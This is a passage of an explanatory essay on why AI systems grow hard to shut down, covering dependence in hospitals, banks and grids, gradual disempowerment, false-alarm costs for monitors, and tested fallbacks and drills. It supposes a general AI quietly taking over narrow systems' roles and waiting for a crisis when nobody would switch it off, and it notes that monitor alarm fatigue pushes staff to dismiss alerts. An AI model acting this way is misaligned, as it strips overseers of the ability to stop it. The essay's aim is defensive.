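A bank that uses an AI system to check payments for fraud has a similar problem. Without the system, the bank can let payments through unchecked and accept the thefts, or hold them until staff can check them, which might leave people without their wages. Power grid operators might use AI to predict demand and wind farm output. Without it, they would have to keep more spare power stations running in case their own forecasts were wrong, and they might have to cut off some customers if they had too few.

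These harms also affect who agrees to act. A shutdown would hurt the hospital's patients immediately and visibly, whereas the danger it averts may be uncertain and spread over everybody. The hospital, the AI company and the patients would all have good reasons to ask for more evidence first, and together their requests could delay the decision by days or weeks.

Limiting AI systems to one field doesn't prevent this, since a system that only reads scans can become as hard to remove as a general one. It could even prepare the way for a takeover. People might come to depend on many narrow systems, then connect them to a general system or replace them with one. The general system would gain their position without having to fight for it, and could wait for a war or another crisis in which nobody would think of switching it off.

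### Losing control without an emergency

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without an emergency to react to. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need weakens if AI systems do most of the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to worry about what its citizens want.

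Competition keeps the process going, since companies that wait for human managers may lose to those that don't. Changes in one area also encourage changes in others, for example when companies run largely by AI use their profits to influence the law. All this can happen without any AI system being hostile or disobeying anyone. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, and there may be no moment at which anyone would shut the systems down. When people finally object, they may no longer have a way to influence what happens.

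Critics reply that people would have AI systems of their own. If those systems were loyal, they could warn their users about losing influence and help them organise to keep it, so people would be unlikely to drift into a future they didn't want. On this view, the real dangers are AI systems that aren't loyal to their users, and small groups of people who use loyal ones to take power.

The reply is convincing for people who own or direct capable AI systems, but less so for everyone else. Workers who go on strike have influence because their employer needs them, and good advice can't replace that influence once the employer no longer needs them. A country might also understand exactly where it was heading and still fear falling behind its rivals if it stopped alone. But the critics are right that none of this is inevitable. People could use taxes, ownership rules or limits on automated decisions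 to keep their influence, if they acted while they still had it.

An off-switch does little in either case. If AI systems run most companies and public services, switching them off would shut down much of the economy. A power cap might slow the process by making AI labour scarcer, but people would have to impose it years before anything looked like an emergency.

### The cost of false alarms

People who stop systems too readily also do harm. They interrupt useful work, and after enough false alarms they may start ignoring real ones. A simple rule is to stop a system when

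chance that the danger is real × harm that stopping it would prevent > cost of stopping it

The rule includes the full cost because people pay it whether or not the alarm is real. The table applies the rule to invented figures for a system that could cause $10 billion in damage.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Stop if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the system | $100 million | 1% |
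| Many people depend on it | $2 billion | 20% |
| Many depend on it, but they have a tested fallback | $200 million | 2% |

As people become more dependent on an AI system, they need stronger evidence of danger before a shutdown is worth the disruption, and gathering that evidence takes time. A takeover could do so much harm that weighing the expected harm against the disruption would justify a shutdown even when the chance of a takeover is tiny. Leaders are unlikely to go that far, because somebody can nearly always describe a tiny chance of catastrophe, and acting on every such chance would mean shutting down everything.

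Real dangers are also rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If staff spent 30 minutes on each, they would need 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Staff would be under great pressure to dismiss alarms quickly.

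The company could instead let software stop any flagged agent automatically. Pausing 1,000 agents out of a million disrupts little work, and staff can restart the harmless ones later. Automatic shutdown is therefore easiest to justify for small, easily reversed steps. But a person should probably decide whether to shut down a hospital's entire system, with a deadline like OpenAI's so that a failure to decide doesn't leave the system running.

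### Making it cheaper to stop

People can limit the harm from a shutdown by preparing while the system is working well. The hospital could keep twelve radiologists instead of eight and have them read some scans without the system's help to keep up their skill. In an emergency, they could read 360 scans a day. If the hospital also knew in advance which 240 could safely wait, it could manage for several days. The bank could keep a simple set of fraud rules that blocks the largest suspicious payments, and the grid's operators could practise running it using their own forecasts.

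Rehearsals show whether such plans work. Once or twice a year, the hospital could schedule a day with its AI system switched off and extra staff ready. It would find out which other systems stopped unexpectedly and who had the authority to order the shutdown. An AI company could stage an alarm and measure each of the four delays separately. A drill based on the events of 27 June, for instance, would test whether staff stop an agent when its strange behaviour has a reassuring explanation.

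Preparation costs money every year, and a hospital or bank that skips it will look more efficient until something goes wrong. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every organisation that uses AI for an essential service to have a tested fallback, much as they require banks to hold reserves. Drawing on its own experience, Hugging Face recommends having a capable model checked and ready on one's own computers before an attack, which suggests that the fallback should include the tools investigators will need. The fallback also has to be separate from the system it replaces. Two hospitals that plan to rely on each other gain nothing if both use the same model, because an order to switch off one system will also switch off the other.
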